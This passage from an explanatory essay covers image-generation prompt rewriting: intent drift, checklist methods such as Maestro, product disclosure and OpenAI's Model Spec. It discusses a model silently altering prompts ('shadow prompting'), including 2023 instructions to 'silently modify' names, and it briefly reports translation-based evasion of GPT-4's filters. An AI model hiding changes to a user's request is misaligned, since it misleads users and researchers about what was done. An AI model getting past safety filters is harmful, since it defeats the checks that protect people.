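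Added details are the more likely cause. Jahani and colleagues read the revised prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added details or changed the phrasing in ways that didn't suit someone copying a picture, though they don't report how often. If a participant describes the woman with the groceries but not what is behind her, and GPT-4 puts her in a supermarket aisle, the addition helps only if the target image also shows a supermarket aisle.

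Language models make such additions even when the task is to correct a single mistake. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model look at faulty pictures and revise their prompts. One prompt was for four brown monkeys, but the picture showed three. The revision restored the number but also put the monkeys on a mossy log in golden sunset light. Across the experiments, the revisions typically lengthened prompts from ten words to between 22 and 25, and 59% to 74% of the revisions added an unrequested setting or lighting. The model was helping to train image models rather than serving users, so the rate in a product could be different.

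The same study shows that an image model can pick up a rewriter's habits. When the researchers told the reviser to favour sunsets and trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on its full revisions, the share of test images with a sunset rose from 2.2% to over 80%. They kept the share below 4% by writing each revision twice, once with the correct detail and once with the mistake, and training only on the difference between the two. The sunset appeared in both versions, so it cancelled out. Without such a precaution, the image model can learn to add details that users didn't request, even when their prompts aren't rewritten.

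Rewriting could also make it harder to learn from each attempt, because a participant who changes one word and gets a different background can't tell whether the word caused it. But the DALL-E 3 group with full rewriting was already behind the other DALL-E 3 group on the first attempt, before anyone had feedback to learn from. If difficulty learning were the main problem, the two groups should have started level and then drifted apart. They also wrote prompts of similar length and revised them to a similar extent. Both groups improved by similar amounts from their first attempt to their best, though this is a crude measure of learning, because the best of ten pictures will usually be better than the first by luck alone.

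So difficulty in learning can't explain the initial gap, though it may have widened the gap later. The experiment didn't include a group that could see the revised prompts, which would have helped settle this.

Another result from the copying study suggests that the language model's writing was not the problem. The researchers gave the target images to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read pictures, and had it write prompts for them. For the target that was easiest to copy, its prompts achieved an average similarity of 0.944, compared with 0.892 for the participants' prompts. Some of GPT-4V's prompts went through the same rewriting step. A language model can therefore write very good prompts for a picture it is given, but the rewriter was given only the participant's description.

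### When rewriting does help

Rewriting prompts without asking questions brought pictures closer to the reference images in APE's simulated interior design tasks. But most studies that favour prompt expansion measure something other than closeness to what the user wanted. In *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022) trained a rewriter called Promptist, first on a small set of prompts engineered by people and then by trial and error. The second stage rewarded images that looked more pleasing and still matched the original request. On Stable Diffusion, Promptist's prompts beat manually engineered ones on automatic scores and in human preference ratings.

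Promptist's additions can be crude. It turned "A car drives on a road" into a prompt that named the painters Greg Rutkowski and Thomas Kinkade and included "Trending on artstation" twice. These additions may well make the picture more attractive. But a preference between two pictures doesn't show which is closer to what the prompt's writer had in mind, unless the writer makes the choice.

Kim, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards*, tested Promptist on four scores. Its prompts raised the score that predicts general human preference from 0.813 to 1.092, and the average score for whether the picture contains what the prompt states from 0.475 to 0.552. Having a language model write 80 plain paraphrases and keeping the best one raised that second score to 0.621. The comparison is a little unfair to Promptist, which had only 16 tries per prompt, but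 it suggests that training for beauty contributes less to accuracy.

Other rewriters learn from what people habitually add to prompts. *NeuroPrompts* (2023) trained a language model on 600,000 prompts written by users of image generators. The next stage used 400,000 more, each cut off at the first comma because the words about style usually come after it. A model trained this way learns what prompt writers tend to put after the comma, such as "octane render" or "very beautiful", though an individual user may want none of it.

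Datta, Ku, Ramachandran and Anderson's work on prompt expansion extended methods like Promptist's by making the results more diverse, according to *MAESTRO* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Variety helps undecided users, but it doesn't make any single picture more likely to match what the user wants.

*Promptify* (2023) comes closer to measuring satisfaction. Its system suggests subject matter and style keywords, and the user steers the suggestions and chooses among them. In a study with 14 people, it produced more appealing images on the first attempt than a widely used tool, with less mental effort. Because users could see and reject each suggestion, the study doesn't show that hidden rewriting would help in the same way.

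More recent evaluations often use several scores, and the gains can differ greatly between them. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a technical report on an open image model, compares the model with and without a step that reasons about the prompt and rewrites it. On Chinese prompts from a benchmark called Qwen-Image-Bench, rewriting raised the creativity score from 48.62 to 56.74. The prompt-matching score rose by three points and the image-quality score by only 0.2. Much of what the rewriter added was therefore invention, which people want when they ask for a logo but not when they want something copied.

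### Checking the new prompt against the old one

Intent drift occurs when a revised prompt drops, contradicts or overrides something the user wanted. Researchers usually measure it by comparing the revised prompt with the original. Kim and colleagues gave both texts to a language model, without telling it which method had produced the revision, and asked whether any of five elements had changed:

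- entity: the car has become a lorry;
- attribute: a red car is now blue;
- count: there are two cars where the user asked for three;
- relation: the car is beside the bridge and no longer under it;
- style: a requested pencil sketch has become a photograph.

(The examples are invented.) Promptist's revisions drifted on five to ten of 64 difficult prompts (7.8% to 15.6%), depending on the element. The researchers' own method, RATTPO, showed no drift on any element.

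*From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026) tries to catch particular errors by representing the prompt as a graph that links each attribute to its object and records the direction of each relation. In one of its examples, several other rewriters omitted or changed the words "black hair". The resulting pictures could still look plausible, and a score that only checked for the main objects would miss the error.

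Even when a rewritten prompt is faithful to the original, the image may not be, so some systems also check the image. *GenPilot* (2025) lists the objects in the original prompt with their colours, numbers and positions, and compares the list with a caption of the finished image. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) describes a rewriter that generates an image from its revised prompt and uses the image to correct the prompt. When the language model reviewed its own text without an image, it barely improved on ordinary rewriting.

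With the picture, the method scored about 2% higher than both the raw prompts and text-only rewriting on two benchmarks, GenEval and DPG-Bench. It is hard to know how much users would notice, because rankings on these benchmarks don't always match public votes. *Boogu-Image-0.1* reports that GPT Image 2 came first of six models in public votes but ranks only in the middle on both benchmarks.

### How Maestro protects the original request

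Wan, Zhou and colleagues' system, Maestro, uses the original prompt as a checklist throughout the rewriting. In one example, the user asks for a studio close-up of an antique book with "knowledge is power" painted in gold on its cover, in thick flowing calligraphy. The system then works as follows:

1. A language model turns the request into yes-or-no questions. For the book there are ten, such as "Is the book antique?" and whether the words are painted in gold.
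2. The language model writes a longer version of the prompt, using general advice on how to describe a picture.
3. The image model draws the picture, and a model that can read images answers the questions about it.
4. Where an answer shows a fault, a language model proposes a change to the prompt that addresses it. Another proposal comes from a general look at the picture and the prompt.
5. The system checks the new prompts against the questions and corrects any that have moved away from the request.
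6. The image model draws again, and another model compares the new picture with the best one so far and keeps the winner.

The process repeats until it reaches a set number of rounds or stops improving. Wan, Zhou and colleagues report that it produced better images than the users' prompts or earlier automatic methods, as judged by both automatic scores and human evaluations.

The first rewrite of the book prompt shows what the checklist can catch. It described the book lying open on a polished mahogany table, with dust floating in a beam of light and a dark oak bookshelf behind. An open book makes it hard to show the cover. One of the ten questions is whether the background is uncluttered and suits a studio, and the picture might fail it because of the bookshelf. The lettering, which two of the questions cover, was a more obvious failure because it still lacked the flowing brushwork the user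 had asked for.

But none of the questions mentions a table or dust. The mahogany table would pass the check however many rounds the system ran, because the user never said what the book should rest on.

### A rewriter that can leave the prompt alone

A checklist repairs a rewrite after the language model has embellished it. *Boogu-Image-0.1* tries to prevent the embellishment by treating its rewriter as "a translator, not an enhancer". The rewriter should leave a prompt essentially unchanged unless it is vague, contradictory or requires reasoning before it can be drawn. For example, "the animal that lays eggs and produces milk" has to become a platypus or an echidna, and "draw the result of 7 × 8" has to become 56.

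This rule seems well suited to the copying task. A participant who had written 35 careful words about a photograph would have got an image based on those words, which might have avoided much of the loss that Jahani and colleagues measured. But nobody has rerun the experiment with a rewriter that follows this rule.

The report argues that under this rule, rewriting can only help. That holds only if the rewriter can tell which prompts are clear, and the report's example shows how hard this is. A user asks for a "Newton's Laws of Motion Poster". The rewriter specifies a navy chalkboard background, three vertical sections, a book, a shopping cart, a rocket and an attribution line at the bottom. The result is probably a better poster than the image model would have made from the original five words. But a physics teacher who wanted one bold drawing of an apple might not consider it an enhancement.

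The report doesn't measure drift. It measures how often people or models prefer the rewritten version, with the score

(wins + ties) / (losses + ties)

If the rewritten version won 50 comparisons, lost 30 and tied 20, the score would be 70/50 = 1.4, and anything above 1 favours rewriting. Larger language models generally scored higher. Such preferences can show that rewriting improves pictures on average, but the average can hide losses. The 30 users whose pictures got worse might include most of those who had written exactly what they wanted, which would violate the rule that rewriting should never hurt.

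The rule also has to suit the image model. *Boogu-Image-0.1* notes that models learn from different styles of caption, so a rewriter that helps one model can make another perform worse. Some image models also produce better images from long prompts, as DALL-E 3 did. For these models, leaving a clear short prompt alone might preserve the meaning but produce a poorer picture.

### Drift in what the user left unsaid

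All of these checks start from the words of the original prompt, so they can't detect drift in anything the user left out. In Kim and colleagues' test, the judge marks an element as "not applicable" if the prompt didn't specify it, and this counts as no drift. The rule makes sense for testing whether the rewriter respected the text, but it lets a rewriter add almost anything to a short prompt and keep a perfect score.

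For the prompt about a car on a road, RATTPO made the car a cream-coloured classic and added a sunlit Mediterranean countryside with olive trees, lavender fields and distant villages. None of this counts as drift, because the original prompt didn't mention a colour or a landscape. But if the user wanted a rainy motorway full of lorries, nearly everything in the picture except the car and the road would be wrong.

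RATTPO gets much of its improvement from the parts of the picture that the drift test ignores. It receives a score for each picture without a description of what the score rewards. After each round, a language model compares the prompts that scored well with those that scored badly and lists possible reasons for the difference, such as the lighting or the setting. Each reason names a detail that the original prompt left open or could have described more precisely. The method then writes new prompts that fill in that detail in different ways.

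Kim and colleagues search for the best-scoring prompt in M(p₀), the set of all prompts that preserve the meaning of the original prompt p₀. For a short prompt, this set is enormous. The particular user would accept only a much smaller subset, and p₀ alone isn't enough to determine which prompts belong to it.

The measure that Li, Chen and colleagues used counts any unrequested setting or lighting against a revision. Applying this to every addition would be too strict, because every picture needs some light and many users would be happy with a sunset. It would overstate drift, which the test that ignores additions understates. To tell welcome additions from unwelcome ones, researchers need information about the user from outside the prompt.

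A target image provides this information, which is why the copying experiment could detect a loss that a comparison of texts might have missed. Records of a person's taste can also provide it. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, ten people had each picked the picture they preferred in eight pairs, and a model used those choices to predict what each person would like. Prompts that RATTPO wrote for one person raised that person's predicted preference by 0.197, and that of the other nine by only 0.021. A rewriter can therefore fill the gaps in a prompt differently for different people. But these gains are predictions from the same model that guided the search, and none of the ten people saw the new pictures.

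A more direct test would be to list the details a rewriter added and ask the person who wrote the prompt which ones they would keep. They might keep both the mahogany table and the olive trees. The share of additions they rejected would measure how far the rewriter had drifted from what they wanted but had not specified, including preferences they discovered only on seeing the list.

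## What do products tell users about rewriting, and should they tell more?

If a rewriter adds a mahogany table to a prompt, the user can reject it before the image is generated only if they know about it. In late 2026, whether they can find out depends largely on how they access the image model. Developers who build on OpenAI's or Google's models can often read the revised prompt. OpenAI's launch announcement for ChatGPT's current image system doesn't describe a way for ordinary users to read it.

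### Who can read the revised prompt

OpenAI's newer image tool also rewrites prompts. According to its documentation, *Image generation* (as of June 2026), a main language model such as GPT-5.5 automatically revises the prompt to improve the result, and a GPT Image model then generates the image. As with DALL-E 3, the developer gets the new text back in a `revised_prompt` field.

The example in the documentation is a request for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". Either animal could have the scarf, the same ambiguity as in TAB's prompt about the girl, the shelf and the green plate. At 26 words, the revised prompt is much shorter than the 93-word one GPT-4 once wrote about ducks, but it still puts the scarf on the otter. It also makes both animals "cute and friendly" and adds a "warm, heartwarming style", which the developer hadn't mentioned. The developer's next message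 is "Now make it look realistic". OpenAI includes it to demonstrate editing, but a developer might also send it after getting a style they hadn't asked for.

A separate OpenAI guide for developers, also titled *Image generation*, covers the current GPT Image 2.5 models, Sunburst and Flare. Developers can use them through the Responses API, where a main model such as GPT-6 Astra calls the image tool during a conversation, or through the Image API, where the prompt goes straight to the image model. The main model does the revising, so developers can avoid its revisions by using the Image API, though something else inside the service could still change the prompt.

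ChatGPT users got the same generation of models in September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) describes several new ways to specify a picture. Users can draw a rough sketch, comment on parts of an image, or start from a template such as "Poster" and add the information, design elements and styles they want. A template works rather like a set of clarifying questions that OpenAI wrote in advance. The announcement doesn't mention revised prompts, but ChatGPT probably still writes them, since the main model in the API does.

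Users can also include "the prompt that got you there" when they share an image. OpenAI doesn't say whether this is the text the user typed or the text the image model received. If it is the typed text, someone who reuses it could get a noticeably different picture, because the main model may revise it differently the second time.

Google gives developers more control over Imagen, one of its families of image models. In March 2026, Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* listed three versions of Imagen 4 and one of Imagen 3 that rewrite prompts by default. Developers can turn this off by setting `enhancePrompt` to false, although Google warns that this may affect image quality and how closely the images match the prompt.

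The Imagen API returns the rewritten prompt only if the original has fewer than 30 words. People who write longer prompts often have a definite image in mind, so the limit hides the rewrite from some of the users with most reason to check it. The copying experiment by Jahani and colleagues suggests that rewriting can do real harm in such cases. Google doesn't explain the limit. It may leave longer prompts mostly alone, in which case there would be little to return.

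In Media Studio, the image page in Google's cloud console, users can click "Help me write", enter a prompt and get an enhanced version, which they can edit or use as it is before any image is generated. Of the products discussed here, Media Studio most clearly offers its rewriting as a draft. But the console is for Google's cloud customers, and most people who want an image for personal use, such as a birthday card, will never open it.

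Google doesn't list any Gemini image model, such as Nano Banana, among the models with this rewriter. Imagen's controls therefore don't show what happens to a prompt in the Gemini app or what its users can see.

People who run an open model themselves can decide how to handle prompt rewriting. In Boogu-Image-0.1, for example, the rewriter is a separate step, so they can read its output, change it or skip the step. Someone who uses the same model through another company's website has only the choices the website offers.

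| Product | Rewrites by default? | Who can see the new text? | Can they edit it or turn it off? | Does it ask first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | probably | the launch announcement describes no way to see it | users can ask for changes; no switch announced | it can, but doesn't have to |
| OpenAI's image tool (Responses API) | yes | the developer | no switch among the listed options | the main model can, unless the developer forces it to draw |
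| OpenAI's Image API | no revision by a main model | not applicable | the developer controls the text sent | no |
| Google's Imagen API | yes | the developer, for prompts under 30 words | the developer can turn it off | no |
| Imagen in Media Studio | offers a draft on request | the console user | the user can edit the draft | no, but the user can check the draft |
| Boogu-Image-0.1, run independently | optional separate step | whoever runs it | yes | depends on the software around it |

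An app built on OpenAI's image tool can add another layer of rewriting. If a customer of a greeting-card app types "a card for my sister", the app may add its own instruction to keep everything cheerful and leave room for a message before OpenAI's main model revises the combined text. Salvaggio (2023), in *Shining a Light on "Shadow Prompting"*, pointed out this extra layer when DALL-E 3 launched. Even if OpenAI disclosed all its changes to a prompt, the customer might still not know what the card company had added.

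### When one model reads, reasons and draws

A revised prompt fully records the image model's input only if the model received nothing else. That was nearly the case with DALL-E 3, which drew from text that GPT-4 wrote. Current tools can also give the model reference photographs, sketches and earlier pictures from the conversation. When the developer asks for the cat and otter to look realistic, the existing picture can supply the pose and the scarf, so the new text doesn't need to mention either. That text alone would poorly explain why the next picture looks as it does.

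Rewriting is even harder to separate from image generation when the model reasons first. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* describes Images 2.0, the predecessor of Images 2.5, as researching a prompt and planning the composition before drawing. It had an instant mode for all ChatGPT users and a thinking mode for paying subscribers, which could also search the web, check its output and generate up to eight related images from one prompt.

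For "a family having breakfast", such a system has to determine the food and the number of children. If the model writes a plan in words and then draws from it, that plan is effectively a revised prompt, and the product could show it. But if the model draws directly from the request, the decision to include pancakes, for example, may exist only as numbers inside the network, leaving the company with no hidden text to reveal.

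Outsiders can't tell which description fits Images 2.0. The Next Web reports that OpenAI called it a "generalist model" or "GPT for images" and declined to say whether it uses diffusion, another method or a mixture. When developers used GPT Image 2 through the image tool, the `revised_prompt` field showed that a separate text existed, but it didn't show whether that text contained all of the planning.

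A product could show a summary of the model's reasoning instead, but the summary might leave out choices the model never put into words. The product could also have an image-reading model compare the finished picture with the request and list the main things the user hadn't mentioned, such as the pancakes, the oak table and the two blond children. Systems such as Maestro and GenPilot already make similar comparisons to check whether an image follows its prompt. This approach would work even without a revised prompt, and it would include the image model's own defaults, which a revised prompt leaves out.

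A description of the picture can't explain why something is missing, though. A user could learn from it that a basketball player doesn't look like LeBron James, but not whether the system had removed his name. The software has to record the deliberate removal of a name when it happens.

If a model can search the web, the product might also need to disclose the facts it looks up. When the model finds a concert's date and puts it on a poster, the user needs to know where the date came from more than which adjectives described the background. They would see a wrong background color right away, but they could print the poster without noticing that the date is wrong.

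### What OpenAI's own guidance asks for

OpenAI (2025) said the October 2025 version of its Model Spec covers the models behind its products, including its API, so the guidance should apply to a language model that revises image prompts. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec addresses underspecified instructions and how far a model should fill in details by itself.

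The version of OpenAI's Model Spec published on 29 October 2026 gives some support to rewriting. OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, describes this as grasping what people actually want instead of following their instructions word for word. A model that receives three words about ducks has to do something like this to draw a good picture.

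But the same document warns against taking this too far. In a passage that the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), it objects to a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, because the model would be replacing that person's judgment with its own. The model may predict what a user would choose after some thought, but it shouldn't treat the prediction as a choice the user has already made.

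The passage's example, a user who might regret sending an angry email, is more serious than a picture of breakfast. But a silent rewriter that adds "pancakes" to a prompt also treats a prediction about what the user wants as the user's choice. This is harmless for most pictures, and a model can't draw anything without making predictions, so the passage is a stronger argument against hiding the prediction than against making it.

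The Spec's advice on unclear requests fits image generation well. In Mowshowitz's summary, a model should cover several readings of an ambiguous request if it can, and ask for clarification as needed. An image system could draw one picture with the scarf on the otter and another with the scarf on the cat. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the 2025 version's rule about stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions "when appropriate" as only a guideline, a weak default that the context of a conversation can override.

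The new version also lists honesty and transparency among its five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. It describes human agency, another of the values, as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A user who asks whether ChatGPT changed their prompt should therefore get a truthful answer. It is less clear whether ChatGPT has to volunteer the information. Human agency suggests that it should, because people can't choose between pancakes and rice if they don't know that ChatGPT chose for them.

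Another part of the Spec, its new guidance on using past conversations and memories, favours silence. Mowshowitz summarises part of this guidance as working such information in silently or naturally when possible, without overriding the details of a request. Suppose ChatGPT remembers that a user's daughter loves horses, and the user asks for a birthday card. A horse could be a pleasant surprise if the card is for the daughter, but puzzling if it is for a colleague. Announcing every remembered fact would be tiresome in conversation, but in a picture a remembered detail can take up half the page.

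The Spec describes what OpenAI wants from its models, so it can't establish how ChatGPT behaves. Constantin reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. The Spec still gives users a fair standard for criticism. It also differs from the text that users extracted from ChatGPT in 2023, which included an instruction to "silently modify" names.

### The case for showing the text

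The most practical reason to show users a revised prompt is that it helps them find out what went wrong. Suppose a user wanted the otter to wear the scarf, but the picture shows it on the cat. If the revised prompt put the scarf on the otter, the image model made the mistake, and another attempt may fix it. If it put the scarf on the cat, another attempt will probably fail the same way, and the user should state who wears it.

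The revised prompt can also reveal additions that the user would not have guessed. Salvaggio notes OpenAI's warning that rewriting can strengthen stereotypes, for example by adding blindfolds to pictures of blind people or canes to pictures of blind marathon runners. Someone who saw a runner with a cane might blame the image model's training and give up. If they saw the cane in the revised prompt, they could delete it.

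People might learn from revised prompts too. One of Google's sample rewrites for Imagen turns a short request for a raccoon in formal clothes, painted in the style of Van Gogh, into a description with "thick, impasto strokes". A user who sees the rewrite and likes the image has learned that "impasto" means thickly applied paint, and can use the word in later prompts. Jahani and colleagues' experiments couldn't test this benefit because no participants saw the revised prompts.

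Authorship is a less practical concern, but it matters to people who want to call a picture their own. In *The Dearth of the Author in AI-Supported Writing* (2024), Max Kreminski describes writing tools that let people produce a lot of text without making a matching number of creative decisions, so the result expresses little of what they meant. Prompt expansion can have the same effect on a picture. The raccoon request has 18 words, and Imagen's rewriter turned it into two prompts of about 130 or 140 words each. Most of the decisions in those prompts, such as the bow tie, the background colours and the dramatic light, came from the language model.

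A user who glances at the 130-word rewritten prompt and clicks "Generate" has decided very little, so showing them the text doesn't make them its author. But seeing it lets them change the bow tie to a cravat or remove the dramatic light, and each change makes the picture a little more theirs. It also lets them describe their own part honestly if someone asks how they made the picture. Both are difficult if they believe the image model worked only from their 18 words.

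Salvaggio's main concern is public accountability. He coined "shadow prompting" for the hidden alteration of a prompt, after shadow banning, in which a social network lets someone post but hides the posts from other people. In his view, a company that changes a prompt without telling the user is exercising power over people who mean no harm, and it can leave them wondering whether they are being censored. Hidden changes also make the model harder to study, because researchers can't separate the image model's biases from the changes the company made to hide them.

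Around 2022, Salvaggio found that DALL-E 2 would draw "men kissing men" but refused to draw "women kissing women". He inferred that OpenAI's safeguards treated the second prompt as more likely to produce pornography, because sexualised pictures of women were common in the training data. He could at least see the refusal. If the system had silently changed the prompt to two women shaking hands, he might have concluded that the model was bad at drawing kisses.

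Later research supports him on this point. Jahani and colleagues could measure how much GPT-4 changed people's prompts only because they had the revised versions.

Salvaggio adapts three recommendations from a report on shadow banning by Gabriel Nicholas of the Center for Democracy and Technology. Companies should disclose their moderation practices and when they use them, use hidden methods sparingly, and give independent researchers access to data. These recommendations concern moderation and don't fully apply to a rewriter that adds scenery such as olive trees. Salvaggio accepts that many hidden changes are benign or even helpful. The duty to tell users seems much stronger when a system has removed or replaced something they asked for than when it has filled in the background.

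### Clutter, indifference and evasion

A product designer could reply that nobody wants to read all this. Imagen makes four images per request by default and can write a different prompt for each, so a request for the raccoon could come with more than 500 words of description. Much of that text would be of little use, including a sentence about a raccoon "elevated to a higher class". Showing it all beside the pictures would make the few details that matter harder to notice.

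This is a good argument against showing the full text to everyone every time, but it doesn't justify making the text unavailable. A product can put the text behind a button, as ChatGPT did with DALL-E 3, if the label is clear enough for people to find it.

Users may also be more interested in the picture than in the prompt. Most participants in the APPO trial were satisfied without seeing the prompts behind their pictures. OpenAI's newer features let people draw a sketch or comment on part of an image, such as a bird that is the wrong colour. This suggests that OpenAI expects many users to prefer showing what they want to reading a prompt.

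This works well for anything visible in the picture. It doesn't help someone who wants to know why the picture lacks a particular person, or whether to use different words next time. Low interest is also weak evidence when people don't know there is a rewritten prompt to read. The forum user who came across ChatGPT's prompt in a file name wanted the whole text once they knew it existed. OpenAI reports more than 3 billion images a week across ChatGPT and its API, so even if users wanted to check the prompt for only one image in a thousand, that would be more than 3 million images a week.

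Disclosure might also make safety rules easier to evade. Salvaggio concedes that someone who doesn't know about a change can't adjust their wording to avoid it. If a user asks for a politician in handcuffs and sees that the system replaced the name with "a political leader", they can then try a nickname or a physical description.

How much this matters depends on the system's other safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes safeguards that refuse a request before it reaches the image model, check the inputs to the image tool, and check the finished image before the user sees it. It doesn't mention rewriting as a safeguard, whereas the DALL-E 3 report featured it prominently. Because the finished image is also checked, someone who finds wording that gets past the earlier steps may still not receive the image.

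OpenAI tested these safeguards with prompts it designed to produce forbidden images. With Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a forbidden image that the system would have shown. The image model may have produced so many safe images by avoiding the forbidden content itself, or the main model may have toned down some of the requests. The test didn't compare disclosed revisions with hidden ones, so it can't show how many more forbidden images disclosure would let through.

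The extraction of ChatGPT's likely instructions for DALL-E 3 suggests that secrecy has not been very reliable protection either. People can also evade filters without knowing how they work. In 2023, Salvaggio quoted researchers at Brown University who translated unsafe requests to GPT-4 into languages with little training data and got useful help towards a harmful goal 79% of the time. GPT-4 is long out of date, but this method required no access to hidden prompts.

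Companies can tell users about a change without publishing the rule behind it. OpenAI already does something similar when it blocks an image in the API. The developer can receive a broad category, such as harassment or violence, and learn whether the problem was in the request or the output, but doesn't see the internal labels or scores. OpenAI advises developers to keep the main message to their customers generic and to use these details for logs, support and light hints. A product that rewrites a prompt could similarly say, "I left out the name because I can't draw real people in this situation." This would help honest users a great deal, and someone trying to evade the rule would learn little more than they could have guessed from seeing an unfamiliar face in the image.

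Another objection to showing users the revised prompt is that it can seem to account for everything in the picture. If the text doesn't mention race, a user may assume that nothing influenced the race of the people shown, when the image model's default determined it. This problem is worse when users see only their own prompt. A product that shows the revised prompt could address it by calling the text "the description sent to the image model" instead of presenting it as an explanation of the picture.

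### Drafts, switches and stated assumptions

An editable draft gives the user the most control, because they can remove an error before the image is generated. It also adds a step to every request. Reading 130 words takes about half a minute, which is a poor use of time if the image appears in ten seconds and is easy to replace. A draft makes more sense for slow or expensive work. OpenAI's guide warns that complex prompts can take up to two minutes. A set of eight related images for a children's book needs a common plan, and checking that plan once could prevent the same mistake on every page.

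A draft could also be shorter than the prompt it represents. Highlighting the additions, or listing the five most important, would let a user who objects to the raccoon's tuxedo find it in a few seconds without reading the whole description. The language model would still write the long version for an image model that works better with one.

An option to turn rewriting off suits people who have already written what they want. Google offers one through its `enhancePrompt` setting, and the photographer who wanted a plain sunflower from DALL-E 3 would have welcomed one. Safety checks can stay on when rewriting is off. Google's warning about quality is worth considering, though, because a user who turns rewriting off for a three-word request may get a worse picture and not know why.

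A switch also doesn't help a user who has never heard of rewriting. Most people keep the default, so what the product shows them in normal use matters more than an option in a settings menu. Putting the full prompt behind a button has the same limitation, although users who see the button at least have a hint that there is something to see.

The least disruptive solution is for the system to draw its best guess and state its main assumptions beside the picture. For the cat and the otter, this could be "I put the scarf on the otter and chose a storybook style". Reading this takes perhaps two seconds, and a user who disagrees can correct either choice without learning what a revised prompt is. The system should first mention anything it removed or replaced, then the guesses that would do the most harm if they were wrong, such as which meaning of "cricket" it chose. It can leave out minor details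 such as the colour of the cups.

Stating assumptions fits OpenAI's guidance well, and it works even if a single model interprets the prompt and generates the image. But a model can state only the assumptions it identifies. If the language model treats the white bride and groom from Dai and colleagues' test as the default, its note may mention the flowers but not the couple.
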